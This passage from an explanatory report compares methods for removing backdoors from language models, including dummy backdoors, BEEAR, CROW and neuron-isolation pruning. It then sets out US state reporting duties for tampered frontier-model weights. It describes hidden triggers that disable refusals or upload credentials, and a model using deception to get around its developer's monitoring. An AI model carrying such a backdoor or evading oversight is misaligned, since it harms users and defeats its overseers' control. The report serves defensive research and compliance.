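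|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0 to 5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3 to 5.4 |
| Pruning the smallest adapter weights | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.0 to 5.5 |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% | 4.9 to 5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6 to 4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2 to 5.4 |

CROW and BEEAR are earlier methods for removing backdoors. BEEAR nearly eliminated the random-string backdoor, but the model's helpfulness fell to 1.6. The dummy backdoor did far better on this model, though it lowered the helpfulness of a Mistral model by 10 to 13 percent. Each success rate comes from only 99 prompts, so a measured rate of 1 percent could reflect a true rate of nearly 5 percent.

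The defender also has to know the hidden behaviour, because a dummy backdoor with a different behaviour may not remove it. A dummy that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor that disabled refusals. After catching an unwanted upload, the software firm could plant a dummy backdoor that uploads fake credentials, but nobody has tested this on an agent's commands. Iwahana and colleagues also haven't tested the method against attackers who know about it.

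Two other methods work even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* searches for strings that act like triggers, finds the neurons they depend on, and prunes only those. On six open models, changing 0.1 percent of the neurons cut attack success rates by more than 95 percent and kept an average of 97 percent of normal performance. The reduction is relative, so a backdoor that worked 70 percent of the time might still work up to 3.5 percent of the time. The contrast with ordinary pruning suggests that which neurons the defender removes matters more than how many.

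*Lethe* (2025) trains a clean model on less than a tenth of the original training examples and merges it with the backdoored one. It also adds harmless explanations of a prompt's keywords to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. In tests across five models and eight attacks, it reduced attack success by up to 98 percent without much loss of normal performance.

In all these studies, the researchers knew the real trigger and could measure how often it still worked. A firm that hasn't found the trigger can repair its model but can't tell whether the repair succeeded. So the software firm should replace its adapter, which is cheap, rather than repair it. Repair makes more sense for a developer that would otherwise lose a very expensive model, as long as it keeps the repaired model under the same restrictions as a suspect one.

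### When the law requires a report

Two US state laws require developers to report certain incidents with frontier models, which both laws define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under both laws, developers must report tampering with a model's weights only if it injures or kills someone.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, when this "results in death or bodily injury". According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. New York's RAISE Act was broader in an earlier version, described in JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, under which compromised weights could be covered if they showed an increased risk of critical harm.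 The amended text from the New York State Senate has the same condition as California's law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
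| Who receives the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Tampering with weights | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury |

A developer that finds a backdoor before anyone is hurt therefore doesn't usually have to tell either state. Such a case could become reportable in two other ways. One is if the model causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in specified ways such as a cyberattack that it carries out without meaningful human oversight. The other, which requires no harm, is if the model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A backdoor that hides the model's actions from its developer might qualify, since neither law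 requires the deception to arise by accident, but that reading is untested.

New York's deadline is much tighter in practice, because the reporting period can start before an investigation has confirmed anything. A large developer that fails to report there faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

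Both laws also require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes. So a developer may have to describe its defences against tampering without having to disclose that they failed.

The software firm has no duty under either law because it doesn't develop frontier models. It may still have to notify customers under its contracts or under data-breach laws if the stolen credentials gave access to their data. It should also warn the contractor and the platform that hosts the adapter, since other firms may be running the same file.
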